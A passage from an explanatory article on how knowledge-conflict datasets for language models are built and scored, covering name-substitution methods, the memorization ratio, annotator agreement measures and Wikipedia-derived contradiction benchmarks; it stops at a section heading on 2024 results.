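# Natural and synthetic knowledge-conflict datasets for language models: how they are built, scored and compared

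## What a knowledge conflict is and two ways to obtain one

A knowledge conflict arises when two sources that a language model could use to answer a question support different answers. One source is the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, which store facts. The others are texts that often accompany the question, such as documents, search results or something the user has pasted in. A conflict can be between the weights and a text or between two texts. Researchers build datasets of such cases to find out which source a model follows and whether its answer reflects the disagreement. They obtain the cases either by falsifying a text or by finding a disagreement that already exists.

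*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a falsified text. The question is "Who did US fight in world war 1?", and in the original passage the United States declares war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The researchers replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage and asked the question again. In their illustration, the model still answers "Germany".

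The second example comes from *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of contradictions that Wikipedia editors had flagged. It concerns Chartreuse, a herbal liqueur that Carthusian monks make. According to one passage, three monks know the secret recipe; according to another, two do. A model given both passages gets full marks only if it reports both numbers, points out that they contradict each other and favours neither. Answering only "two" gets partial credit.

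Longpre and colleagues know that "Taiwan" is false because they inserted it themselves, but nobody scoring an answer about how many monks know the Chartreuse recipe can be that certain. The monks presumably know, and the producer, Chartreuse, refers on its history page to "the only two people who know" the formula. But *Everything you need to know about Chartreuse* (The Thinking Drinkers, 2024) counted three monks, each with two-thirds of the recipe, so none has all of it. Wikipedia's editors have since settled on two in both places. They may well be right, though the company has a commercial interest in presenting the recipe as a closely kept secret.

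### Memory, supplied text and retrieval

A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training, and its contextual knowledge is what it receives in its input. To find the parametric answer, a researcher asks the question without an accompanying text, which is called closed-book questioning. In open-book questioning, the researcher supplies a text, and the contextual answer is the one that text supports. In the first example, the parametric answer is Germany and the contextual answer is Taiwan.

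In practice, open-book questioning mostly takes the form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds documents that look relevant and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. RAG is largely meant to help when what a model learned in training is incomplete or out of date. Augenstein (2026) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore the supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned, which makes RAG less effective for this purpose.

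A model should sometimes follow the text it is given and sometimes its memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the football world champions. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, so a model whose training ended before that match needs the text to answer correctly. But an attacker can plant a false statement in the same position in the input, and then the model should rely on its memory.

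A model may also have no stored answer that conflicts with the text. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models false statements and found that some of the smaller ones almost never named a book's true author, which looks like faithful reading. When asked for the authors without any false statement, however, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models (an openly released family) up to 2.8 billion parameters got none right. Their answers therefore reveal little about how they weigh memory against text. In the same closed-book test on world capitals, models above about 1.4 billion parameters got at least 85% right, so the false statements did conflict with what they had learned.

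A closed-book check is also useful because the same document may contradict one model's answer and agree with another's. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) describes a procedure that first collects each model's closed-book answers, then keeps only the questions on which the answer and the document disagree. This left 33% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA for Llama 2 7B and 15% for the larger Mixtral 8x7B. A set of context-memory conflicts is therefore specific to one model, and a researcher who reuses it on another without checking will include many questions where nothing conflicts.

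### Three kinds of conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), provides the usual classification, which has three types that the monks example can illustrate. A context-memory conflict occurs when a model answers "three" from memory and then receives only the passage with two monks. An inter-context conflict occurs when the model receives both passages, because the texts contradict each other whatever the model remembers. An intra-memory conflict occurs within the model's own memory, as when it has no text and answers "two" to one phrasing of the question and "three" to another.

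Intra-memory conflict is the least studied kind. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces it mainly to contradictory information in the training data, and notes that experimenters have less control over it than over a context-memory conflict, which they can steer by adding text. It also means that a model may not have a single parametric answer to a question. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked 32 models closed-book questions about little-known facts on which web pages disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910. Each of the 1,094 questions has two or more accepted answers. The best model, Kimi-K3, gave all of them 52.4% of the time and only some of them another 45.3% of the time. So a strong model often holds two accounts of a fact, and an experimenter who records the one it gives as its belief may be leaving out the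 other.

Context-memory conflicts interest researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because they help show whether an answer came from memory or from the text. When both sources point to Germany, the answer "Germany" gives no clue to its origin, but when they differ, the output shows which one prevailed and a researcher can trace how. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", keeping only facts that the model completed correctly without the redefinition. In GPT-2, the false completion scored higher than the true one in 96% of cases, and the researchers could follow both candidates layer by layer. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) exchanges internal activations between prompts whose false claim has high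 stated authority and prompts where it has low authority, to test whether the difference affects which source prevails. However, each result shows only which source prevails under a particular wording. With the same false statement in place, Fouilhé and colleagues changed the share of memorized answers in Qwen3-14B by 95 percentage points just by turning the question into a sentence beginning "Of course".

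### Three questions about naturalness

Xu and colleagues sort existing datasets by how their makers produced the conflict: by substituting a name, having a language model write text, or using human annotation. All five context-memory datasets in their list use substitution or generation. These labels are rather coarse. ConflictingQA, by Wan and colleagues, is listed under generation because a language model wrote its questions, but its evidence consists of real web pages.

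It is more informative to ask whether a dataset's questions came from people who wanted to know the answers, whether someone really published its texts, and whether the disagreement existed before the researchers built the dataset. A conflict is fully natural if all three are true and fully synthetic if none are. Most datasets fall somewhere in between.

*MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) generates its conflicts from facts in Wikidata, a public database. One language model devised contradictory versions of the facts, and another turned both the original and contradictory versions into prose. The benchmark has 1,080 pairs of passages, compared with 253 questions in WikiContradict. Lee and colleagues note that collected conflicts are realistic but limited in coverage, while generated ones can be produced in any quantity but are often less natural.

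| Dataset | Did someone really ask? | Did someone publish the text? | Was the disagreement there already? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, on Natural Questions | Yes, in a search engine | No, the researchers altered it | No |
| Hou and colleagues | No, annotators wrote the question | Yes, with small edits | Yes |
| Pan and colleagues | No, a language model wrote it | Yes, but the tested model never sees it | Yes |
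| Lee and colleagues | No, the task is to spot the contradiction | No | No |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | No, it comes from a template | No | No |

Writing the questions, altering the texts and creating the disagreements each introduce a different problem. An annotator who sees both passages will write a question about the exact point where they disagree, which people typing queries into a search engine seldom do. An altered text may be implausible in ways its makers never intended. For example, Taiwan was a Japanese possession in 1917, so a model may be correct to reject a text saying that the United States declared war on it that year. When researchers create the disagreement themselves, they also choose its form, and a swapped name is much simpler than a disagreement between two historians who count differently.

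Answering "yes" also has a drawback, as the example of the monks showed. When nobody created the disagreement, it doesn't come with a record of which answer is correct.

### How researchers score answers

The simplest scoring method is exact match. A program removes capital letters, punctuation and articles from the model's answer and from the gold answer (the one that the dataset counts as correct), then checks whether the two strings are identical. The memorization ratio, the usual score for synthetic conflicts, uses exact match to find the answers that match either the original or the substitute, and gives the share of them that match the original. Exact match takes little compute and is perfectly consistent, but it is too strict. In one of Longpre and colleagues' examples, the original answer was "the Houston Astros" and the model replied "the astros", which the program counted as matching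 neither answer. They also tested passages in which they had only swapped a name for an alias, and read 40 of the answers that had matched nothing. In 40% of these, the model had given a form of the original answer. A common, looser method is to look for the expected name anywhere in the reply, as Fouilhé and colleagues do in the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words).

When answers are whole sentences, or when researchers want to know whether two documents disagree, they can use classifiers trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradiction can be hard to judge. For example, "two monks know the recipe" does not contradict "three monks know the recipe", because if three know it, then two do. The sentences contradict each other if the first says "only two monks", or if the reader assumes the writer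 meant that.

People disagree about such cases too, so dataset makers have two or more annotators label the same items and report how well they agree. The raw percentage flatters them. Suppose two annotators each mark 90% of responses "partially correct" and the rest "incorrect", entirely at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

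where A is the agreement observed and E the agreement expected by chance. The random annotators score 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. With the same lopsided labels, a raw agreement of 94% comes to a kappa of only 0.67. Hou and colleagues, whose models mostly produced partially correct answers, report kappas between 0.58 and 0.88 depending on the prompt. They also dropped 7 of the 55 questions in that exercise because the inconsistency itself turned out to be unclear.

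Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose and is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. On an ordered scale, it can also count small disagreements as less serious than large ones, which suits ratings such as "supports", "unclear" and "refutes".

Because human labels are slow to collect, much recent work uses a language model as judge. The judge receives the question, the gold answers, the response and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict. Its accuracy depends heavily on the model. When Hou and colleagues compared several judges with their own labels, accuracy ranged from 26% for Mixtral 8x7B to 87% for GPT-4. Even a fairly accurate judge can err consistently in one direction. Mistral 7B often gave both answers and then gave reasons to discount one of them, which the rules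 do not count as correct. People accepted 10 of its 48 responses and the Llama 3 70B judge accepted 19, while for Llama 3 70B's own responses the two totals were the same. A larger test would not average out this kind of error, because it depends on the style of the model being judged.

In 2025, Lee and colleagues considered model judges too unreliable and scored everything by hand. A year later, Pan and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. The same model had written the questions and was also among those tested. It gave complete answers 45% of the time, less often than four other models. This is mildly reassuring about favouritism, but it doesn't show how the model would have scored with a different judge.

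## Making a synthetic conflict and computing the memorization ratio

Researchers who make a synthetic conflict know both answers in advance, so they can score a model simply by checking which one it gave. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues built an automatic procedure based on this, and much of the later work on synthetic conflicts either reuses it or tries to fix its flaws.

### Swapping the answer

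The procedure starts with a question-answering dataset in which each item has a question, a gold answer and a passage containing that answer. A named-entity recognizer, a program that finds and labels names in text, selects the items whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or location. The researchers discard the rest, which excludes questions that ask why or how. A second program matches each answer to its Wikidata entry, which supplies other names for the same thing and lets the researchers look up how often people view the answer's Wikipedia page.

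The next step is to replace every mention of the original answer in the passage with a substitute. Longpre and colleagues used four rules for choosing one. Corpus substitution draws another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a person replaces a person. Popularity substitution draws an entity of the same type from Wikidata, with page views in a chosen range. Type-swap substitution picks an answer of a different type. Alias substitution uses another name for the same entity, which creates no conflict and so shows how much a change of wording alone affects a model.

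One of their questions, "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", comes with a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates. The table shows how each rule changes the passage, along with the researchers' own ratings of 80 to 100 passages of each kind. For fluency, they judged whether the substitute fitted grammatically. For correctness, they marked the words in the altered passage that answered the question and checked whether these were the substitute.

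| Rule | Who guards the gates | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Alias | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Corpus | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type swap | the United Nations | 16% | not rated |

Even the unmodified passages scored only 91% for correctness, and each row has so few examples that a gap of a few points means little. The bigger limitation is that fluency here covers only grammar. "Mary Quant" is grammatical in a sentence about the keeper of the keys to the kingdom, but no reader who has heard of the fashion designer would believe it.

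Finally, the researchers keep only the questions that the model answered correctly when given the original passage. A wrong answer after the swap is then likely due to the swap rather than to the question being too hard. However, this filter doesn't establish that the model already knew the answer, since it may have copied it from the passage. Establishing that would take a closed-book check, which this procedure doesn't include. Evidence of memory comes only after the swap, when the model gives the original answer even though it is no longer in the input.

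### The memorization ratio

After the swap, every response falls into one of three groups. Let p_o be the share of responses that match the original answer and p_s the share that match the substitute. The rest count as "other". The memorization ratio is

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

A ratio of 0 means that every answer matching one of the two came from the text, and a ratio of 1 means that every such answer came from memory. The "other" responses appear nowhere in the formula, which matters a great deal. Suppose two models each answer 640 questions:

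| | Original | Substitute | Other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 | 384 | 160 | 96 / 480 = 0.20 |
| Model B | 24 | 96 | 520 | 24 / 120 = 0.20 |

The ratios are identical, but model A followed the text on 60% of the questions, while model B did so on 15% and gave neither answer on 81%. The ratio leaves out that 81%, so it doesn't show that model B mostly breaks down when the passage changes. Model B's ratio is also less certain, because it is based on 120 responses instead of 480. If the questions are independent, its 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.27, compared with 0.16 to 0.24 for model A. Anyone who publishes the ratio should therefore publish the three shares too, as Longpre and colleagues did.

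They also read 40 "other" responses to corpus substitution. Nearly half were made up, such as "the oiled bird" when a passage claimed that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile". Another 17.5% were irrelevant words from the passage. A fifth were the original or substitute answer in a form that exact match missed, so they should have been counted in the formula. The sample is small, but it suggests that "other" reflects at least two problems, model errors and overly strict scoring.

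### Results from the T5 era

The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) versions of T5, a language model that Google released in 2019, on question-answering data with one retrieved passage per question. After corpus substitution, the model fine-tuned on Natural Questions (real queries to a search engine) still gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and the model fine-tuned on NewsQA (questions about news articles) did so in up to 75%. The Natural Questions model seldom gave the substitute answer more than half the time.

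These percentages are now of historical interest, but where memory prevailed is still instructive. The Natural Questions model had a memorization ratio of 27.1% on test questions whose answers also occurred in the fine-tuning data, and 1.5% on the rest. So T5 was mostly repeating answers it had learned during fine-tuning, and where it had learned none, it had no remembered answer to conflict with the passage. As with the small models that could not name any authors, a low ratio here does not show that the model read the passage faithfully.

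On questions with familiar answers, the memorization ratio rose with model size, from under 15% for the 60-million-parameter T5 to at least 50% for the 11-billion-parameter one. It also rose when the passages used in fine-tuning were less relevant, presumably because the model had then learned that passages often don't help. When the substitute was implausible because a name replaced a date or a number, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. Longpre and colleagues treat this as partial protection against misinformation, which is reasonable, but the memorization ratio counts the same behaviour as over-reliance on memory.

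An extractive model, which can only copy words from the passage, had a memorization ratio close to zero because the swap had removed the original answer. Yet it gave "other" answers, which the ratio does not capture, to at least 15% of the questions it had got right before the swap, and to 27% on NewsQA.

To reduce reliance on memorized answers, the researchers added altered passages to the fine-tuning data, equal to a quarter of its original size. The memorization ratio on questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, and on NewsQA from 21.4% to 25.8%. On the training questions, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, as one would expect if memorized answers had been helping there. However, the training rewards the model for following the passage whether or not it is true, which would also make the model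 easier to deceive.

### Several passages at once

A retrieval system normally supplies many passages, not one. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) repeated the experiment with up to 100 passages, replacing the answer in every passage that mentioned it. The model was Fusion-in-Decoder, which is based on T5 and encodes each passage separately, then combines them while writing the answer. The table gives the results on Natural Questions in percent, with "other" as the remainder.

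| Passages in training / at test | Original | Substitute | Other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| 20 / 1 | 1.2 | 70.6 | 28.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 / 20 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 / 1 | 1.1 | 71.3 | 27.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 / 100 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 33.1 | 3.6 |

Chen and colleagues compare the 3.6% with a ratio of 27% from the 2021 experiments and conclude that memorization is rare in a realistic system. The conclusion seems right, although the number of passages does not explain the whole gap, since their own one-passage model had a ratio of only 14.1%. The number of passages used in training matters more than the number at test time, since a model trained with 100 passages and tested with one had a ratio of 1.5%. A single retrieved passage contained the answer 48.5% of the time and a set of 100 contained it 88.7% of the time, so relying on the input was a much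 better strategy for the model trained with 100.

The two middle rows are a real example of models A and B. Their ratios are nearly the same, at 1.6% and 2.0%, but the share of "other" answers is 28% in one row and 49% in the other.

The researchers then altered only some of the passages, which turns a context-memory conflict into an inter-context one. When they altered a random half of the relevant passages, the model gave the original answer in 52% of cases and the substitute in 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. They infer that the model uses its memory to break ties. That may be so, but the original answer now also appears in the text, so giving it no longer shows that the model answered from memory. The model may also give a randomly chosen substitute less often because it fits the surrounding text badly. When Chen and colleagues used more realistic alternatives, taken from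 outdated articles or from another reading of the question, the model did favour the original less.

Altering a random quarter of the passages changed the answer in about 8% of cases, whereas altering the quarter that the search system or the model itself ranked highest changed it in about 30%. The model apparently based its answers on only a handful of passages.

Some synthetic conflicts negate or cast doubt on the original answer without supplying a substitute. In another test, the researchers changed a sentence saying that the 1995 Buffalo Bills won their division to say that they did not, or that they might. With 100 passages, and every sentence containing the answer changed, the model still gave the old answer in 71% to 87% of cases. The memorization ratio cannot measure this failure because there is no substitute answer to count. It's also unclear whether the model remembered "1995"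 or copied it from the text despite the "not".

Their last experiment bears on whether synthetic conflicts can stand in for natural ones. They trained a calibrator, a small separate model that decides when to withhold an answer, to recognize sets of passages that disagree. A calibrator trained on half-substituted passages was 98.6% accurate on passages of the same kind, but only 13.6% accurate on conflicts from AmbigQA, whose questions have several valid readings, and 28.6% accurate on conflicts between older and newer versions of Wikipedia. Training on AmbigQA instead, with about a seventh as much data, gave 87.9% and 79.8% on those two. The Wikipedia comparison used only 55 questions, but the differences are very large. The first calibrator seems to have learned to detect substitutions rather than disagreement between passages.

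### Template sentences

Because passages are messy, some researchers prefer a single sentence with one false word. The usual source is CounterFact, a dataset from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They built it because they wanted to change facts inside a model by altering its weights and needed false facts to insert.

Each of the 21,919 records starts from a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Handwritten templates turn the subject and relation into the beginning of a sentence, such as an athlete's name followed by "plays the sport of". The false object comes from other triples with the same relation, so a city replaces a city. Each record also has two paraphrases of the sentence and ten prompts about similar subjects for which the true object still holds. These ten prompts test whether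 an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris also changes the model's answers about other things in Seattle.

A researcher can turn such a record into a context-memory conflict by putting the false statement in the prompt and leaving the model's weights unchanged. Ortu and colleagues do this with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google". This format is convenient for interpretability because the answer comes at a fixed position and is often a single word.

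Scoring usually compares the probabilities that the model gives to the true and the false object as the next word. This removes the "other" category, so a false object can score higher than the true one even when both are unlikely. In a sample of 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, the right word had an average probability of 27%, so most of the probability went to other words.

CounterFact also needs to be filtered for each model. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22% of the records Meng and colleagues tested it on, and the larger GPT-J did so in 16%. In those records, the false statement contradicts the facts but not what the model would have said.

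### Fluent counter-evidence

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that bad editing was responsible for the prevailing view that language models cling to what they remember. In one of their examples, substitution produces the sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". ChatGPT, asked for the capital of the USA, answered Washington D.C. The sentence is grammatical, so it would have passed the 2021 fluency check, but everything in it except "London" still points to Washington.

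Their dataset, ConflictQA, replaces editing with writing. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question closed-book and writes a paragraph of background in support.
2. The researchers choose a contrary answer, and ChatGPT writes a new passage arguing for it.
3. A natural language inference classifier checks that each passage really supports its answer. In a manual check of 200 examples it was right 99% of the time.
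4. The model answers again with its own paragraph as evidence. If its answer changes, the researchers drop the question, on the grounds that the belief was never firm.

The questions come from PopQA, which covers entities in Wikidata, and StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Each model gets its own dataset because the procedure begins with the model's own answers. Of PopQA's 14,267 questions, 9,544 remained for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. Xie and colleagues made the test multiple choice to avoid problems with string matching, with the remembered answer, the contrary answer and "uncertain" as options.

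When the counter-evidence was made by substituting names, the models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, mostly kept their memorized answers, as in 2021. When they were given only machine-written counter-evidence, they usually followed it. On PopQA, the memorization ratio was then 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4, 15.8% for PaLM 2 and under 5% for all five open models. The researchers examined 50 cases in which a model kept its memorized answer despite the counter-evidence, and attributed 34 of them to ambiguous passages, leading questions or matters of common sense.

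This overturned the earlier finding, at least for single-sided evidence, but it is less clear whether fluency was the cause. For the substitution condition, Xie and colleagues swapped the name in the paragraph the model had written to defend its original answer, which made the text very incoherent. The machine-written passages were more coherent, but they also argued for their answer. One fluent but implausible passage claims that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites the French government's website as proof. When the researchers showed ChatGPT both sides but cut the counter-evidence down to the bare answer, its acceptance of the contrary answer fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. So length and argument matter too, and we can't separate their effects from fluency's in this comparison.

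With one passage supporting each answer, the ratio rose from 8.9% to 65.4% for GPT-4 and from 3.7% to 43.0% for ChatGPT. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The rise alone is weak evidence for that, because adding a passage that supports the remembered answer would also raise the ratio of a model with no memory. Such a model, choosing at random, would score 50%, which is above ChatGPT's ratio and below GPT-4's. Order had a larger effect in some models. For Llama 2 7B, the ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its remembered answer came first and 82.8% when it came second.

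The experiment with bare answers gives better evidence for the influence of memory. Cutting the evidence for the remembered answer down to the answer itself made no real difference to how often ChatGPT chose it (43.9% of the time, compared with 42.7% with the full evidence). A supporting argument apparently matters only when the answer is new to the model.

### Substitution in 2026

Researchers still swap names, but a language model now usually makes the swap, often for a different purpose. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study whether a model favours documents in the language of the question. They take a fact that appears in, for example, the Korean Wikipedia article on a subject but not in the English one. GPT-5.6-Terra then writes a contradictory version into the English article, changing a core detail such as a name, quantity, date or location consistently throughout.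 To confirm that the false answer can be found, they have another model answer the question from the altered article, and it succeeds 98.8% of the time.

They then reverse the 2021 filter, keeping only questions that the tested model gets wrong from memory and that concern events after its training data ends. On average, 23.8% of the questions remain. The filter is meant to keep the model's memory from favoring either of the two contradictory documents. The documents stay the same and only the language of the question changes, so any difference in the answers must come from the language. The eight models they tested tended to follow the document written in the same language as the question.

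*MemoReason* (2026) also replaces familiar entities with fictitious ones to keep models from relying on memory. It leaves the structure of the document, the question and the reasoning steps unchanged. Each entity has a set of attributes that must agree wherever it appears. For a person, these include age, nationality, gendered word forms and relationships; for a law, they include its name and reference code. This addresses the problem of London and the Washington Monument, since the details around the name change along with it.

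Substituted text is also used to train models. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct answers, on a mixture of inter-context and context-memory conflicts. For HotpotQA questions, which require combining two documents, it replaces the answer in the second document and leaves the surrounding text unchanged. It also draws on ConflictBank, a collection of true and false evidence for the same questions. On ConflictBank, Qwen2.5-7B reached an F1 score, which measures word overlap between the response and the gold answer, of 82.8 with ReCon's method and 76.6 with standard reinforcement learning.

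Their gold answer is always the true one, whether it comes from the model's memory or from a document. The ConflictBank procedure may give only false documents to a model that knows the answer, and the model earns the reward by ignoring them. If the model is wrong, it may get only a true document, and it earns the reward by adopting that document's answer. This goal is more sensible than always following the text, but it is much harder to meet, because a model given a single document has little to judge it by except its own confidence and how the document reads. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what false documents in ConflictBank look like.

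A similar difficulty affects *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark is also called ConflictQA but is unrelated to the one by Xie and colleagues. It tests conflicts between text and a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples. A model proposes a plausible wrong answer, the researchers put it into the triples, and GPT-4o writes a matching encyclopedia-style text. The tested model then gets true evidence in one format and false evidence in the other. On the simpler questions, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 90.2 when the text and triples agreed, 68.5 when only the text was false, and 46.7 when only the triples were false.

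Zhao and colleagues conclude that models fail to identify the reliable evidence. But it isn't obvious how a model could, since the researchers made the false evidence plausible and attached no sources or dates. A model would have to rely mainly on its memory to favour the true answer, so its score probably depends on how much it already knows as well as on how it weighs evidence. The more interesting result is the large gap between false text and false triples, which avoids this problem because both conditions use the same questions.

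### Why researchers go on making conflicts

The best argument for synthetic data is that it gives researchers control. The question, the model and nearly all of the passage stay the same, so if the answer changes, the swap caused it. Researchers can also vary one property at a time. Longpre and colleagues tested whether the popularity of the substitute matters by inserting five people of increasing fame for the same question, a series nobody could assemble from naturally occurring contradictions. T5 gave the substitute as its answer more often when the name was more famous, but only on questions close to its training data.

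Synthetic conflicts are also easy to make, and researchers can create new ones for each model. The benchmark of Ki and colleagues has about 12,000 questions, while Hou and colleagues collected a few hundred, which makes it hard to detect small differences between models or between kinds of conflict.

Knowing the answer on each side also makes the results easier to interpret. When a model gives the substitute, the researcher can be fairly sure it came from the text, because nobody had made that claim before.

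Changing one name is an incomplete control, however, because it also affects the passage's coherence, its plausibility and how strongly the remaining words point to the old answer. The contrast between the 2021 and 2023 results shows how much these side effects can matter. Rewriting the whole passage fixes the incoherence but also changes the length, the style and the force of the argument.

### What the ratio takes for granted

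The memorization ratio has a clear meaning if the model has memorized one answer, the text supports one answer, the two answers don't overlap, and the model should follow the text over its memory. Any of these four conditions can fail, even in synthetic data.

Pan and colleagues found that strong models have often memorized more than one accepted answer to a question. Xie and colleagues also found unstable answers. When given the paragraph it had written to support its answer, Vicuna-33B changed its answer on 16.6% of the PopQA questions that had reached this step, and Llama 2 70B did so on 2.3%. Dropping these questions makes the ratio easier to interpret, but the ratio then covers only the facts on which a model's answers are most stable. Susceptibility scores measure how far a text shifts the probabilities of different answers, so they don't require identifying a single remembered answer.

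A passage can likewise support more than one answer. In one altered passage from 2021, Abby graduates from "Canberra" and then earns a master's degree from Georgia State. Asked where she went to college, the model replied "georgia state university". The passage supports that answer, but the program classified it as "other". Of the "other" responses that the researchers examined for corpus substitution, one in eight were also correct according to the passage.

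The two answers can overlap in spelling, as when a model says "Amsterdam" and the substitute is "New Amsterdam". They can also both be correct. The United States fought both Germany and Austria-Hungary in the First World War, so if the program had happened to pick Austria-Hungary instead of Taiwan as the substitute, a model that still answered "Germany" would have raised the ratio without making a mistake. Random sampling from other answers of the same type does not prevent this.

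The condition most often forgotten is that the model should follow the text, perhaps because this was reasonable in 2021, when researchers worried that models ignored updated documents. It fails when the passage is false and the task is to answer truthfully. Xie and colleagues' version of ConflictQA contains both true and false passages, because the counter-evidence is false where the model's original answer was correct and true where it was wrong. For example, one model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal* until it was given a passage naming the real producer, Otto Preminger. In closed-book questioning on PopQA, GPT-4 was right 50.8% of the time and wrong 48.7%. If a dataset kept those proportions, a model that always answered correctly would have a memorization ratio of about 50%. A model that always followed the passage would have a ratio of 0 and be wrong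 about half the time.

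## Collecting contradictions from Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a good source of natural conflicts because volunteer editors have already marked some of the contradictions. Both sides of a conflict also come from the same encyclopedia, so a model can't choose between them by trusting the better publisher.

Hou and colleagues built WikiContradict from these marks. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, instead used an AI agent to search for unmarked contradictions. They built the WikiCollide dataset with the agent's help and estimated how much of Wikipedia contradicts itself.

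### From an editor's tag to a question

Wikipedia editors who notice a problem they can't fix immediately can leave a maintenance tag, a short notice in the article. Three of these tags mark contradictions: "inconsistent" and "self-contradictory" for statements that conflict within one article, and "contradict-other" for conflicts between articles. In February 2024, Hou and colleagues collected about 1,200 articles with these tags. People who prepare Wikipedia for training language models usually remove the tags and keep the text, so models are trained on both statements without the warning.

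The researchers annotated the data themselves. They examined 261 tags, first checking whether each was justified, which could take some work. For example, the article on the 10th Garrison Division of the Chinese army had an unexplained tag from December 2018. Hou and colleagues found the reason in the edit history, where the editor had commented "disbanded then 3 more years of events?" The article dated the division's end to April 1956 but described its activities until 1959. They judged only 130 of the tags to be justified, so a tag alone is weak evidence of a contradiction.

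For each valid tag, an annotator copied the two contradictory passages and edited them lightly so that each made sense alone, mostly by replacing words such as "she" or "the division" with a name. If the information came from a table, the annotator turned it into a sentence. The annotator then recorded why the passages conflict, classified the contradiction, and wrote at least one question that the passages answer differently. This took about 30 minutes per tag, and longer when the Wikipedia editor had left no explanation.

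The result was 253 instances, each with a question, two passages and two answers. There are nearly two instances per valid tag, so some share a contradiction, and a model that overlooks a contradiction in one question will probably overlook it in another. Slightly more than half of the questions (133) are yes/no.

In 161 instances the contradiction is explicit, as with the two and three monks who know the Chartreuse recipe. The other 92, or 36%, are implicit, which means that a reader has to work something out before the contradiction appears. The example that Hou and colleagues give is the sinking of the liner *Lusitania* in 1915. One passage gives 761 survivors. The other gives no number of survivors, but it puts the number of people aboard at 1,959 and the number killed at 1,195, which leaves

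1,959 − 1,195 = 764

survivors. A model has to do this subtraction before it can notice that anything is wrong, and a program that looks for the string "764" in the passages will not find it. The passages differ in another way as well. The one with 761 survivors counts 1,266 passengers and 696 crew, or 1,962 people, which is three more than the other passage has. The two accounts may simply have counted different people as being aboard.

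### Five prompts and three grades

Each question is given to a model in five prompts. Prompt 1 includes no passage, so the model answers from memory. Prompts 2 and 3 supply one passage each, and prompt 4 supplies both. Prompt 5 also supplies both and adds an instruction to reflect the whole context, even if this means giving contradictory information. In all five, the model is told to give "a short answer", which somewhat discourages it from giving two.

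When a model is given two passages, its response is correct if it gives both answers, makes clear that they conflict and favours neither. It is partially correct if it gives only one of the answers, or gives both but prefers one. It is incorrect if it matches neither answer or treats both as true, for example by stating that someone was born on two different dates. Invented details don't count against a response unless they contradict its main answer.

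The difference between a correct and an incorrect response can be small. Hou and colleagues instruct their automatic judge to mark a response correct if it presents each answer as possible, and incorrect if it "merely combines" the answers and presents both as possible. Their worked examples are clearer. "Either 117 years old or 115 years old" is correct, while "both 115 years old and 117 years old" is incorrect because a person can't be two ages at once.

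The ban on preferring an answer is a bigger problem, because it gives no credit for knowing which source is right. In another worked example, the accepted answers for the number of member states in the United Nations are 193 and 194, and a response that mentions both but settles on 194 is partially correct. The UN has 193 members, but a response that settled on 193 would get the same grade. The rule makes sense if the passages are equally credible, as Hou and colleagues assume.

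### Results from 2024

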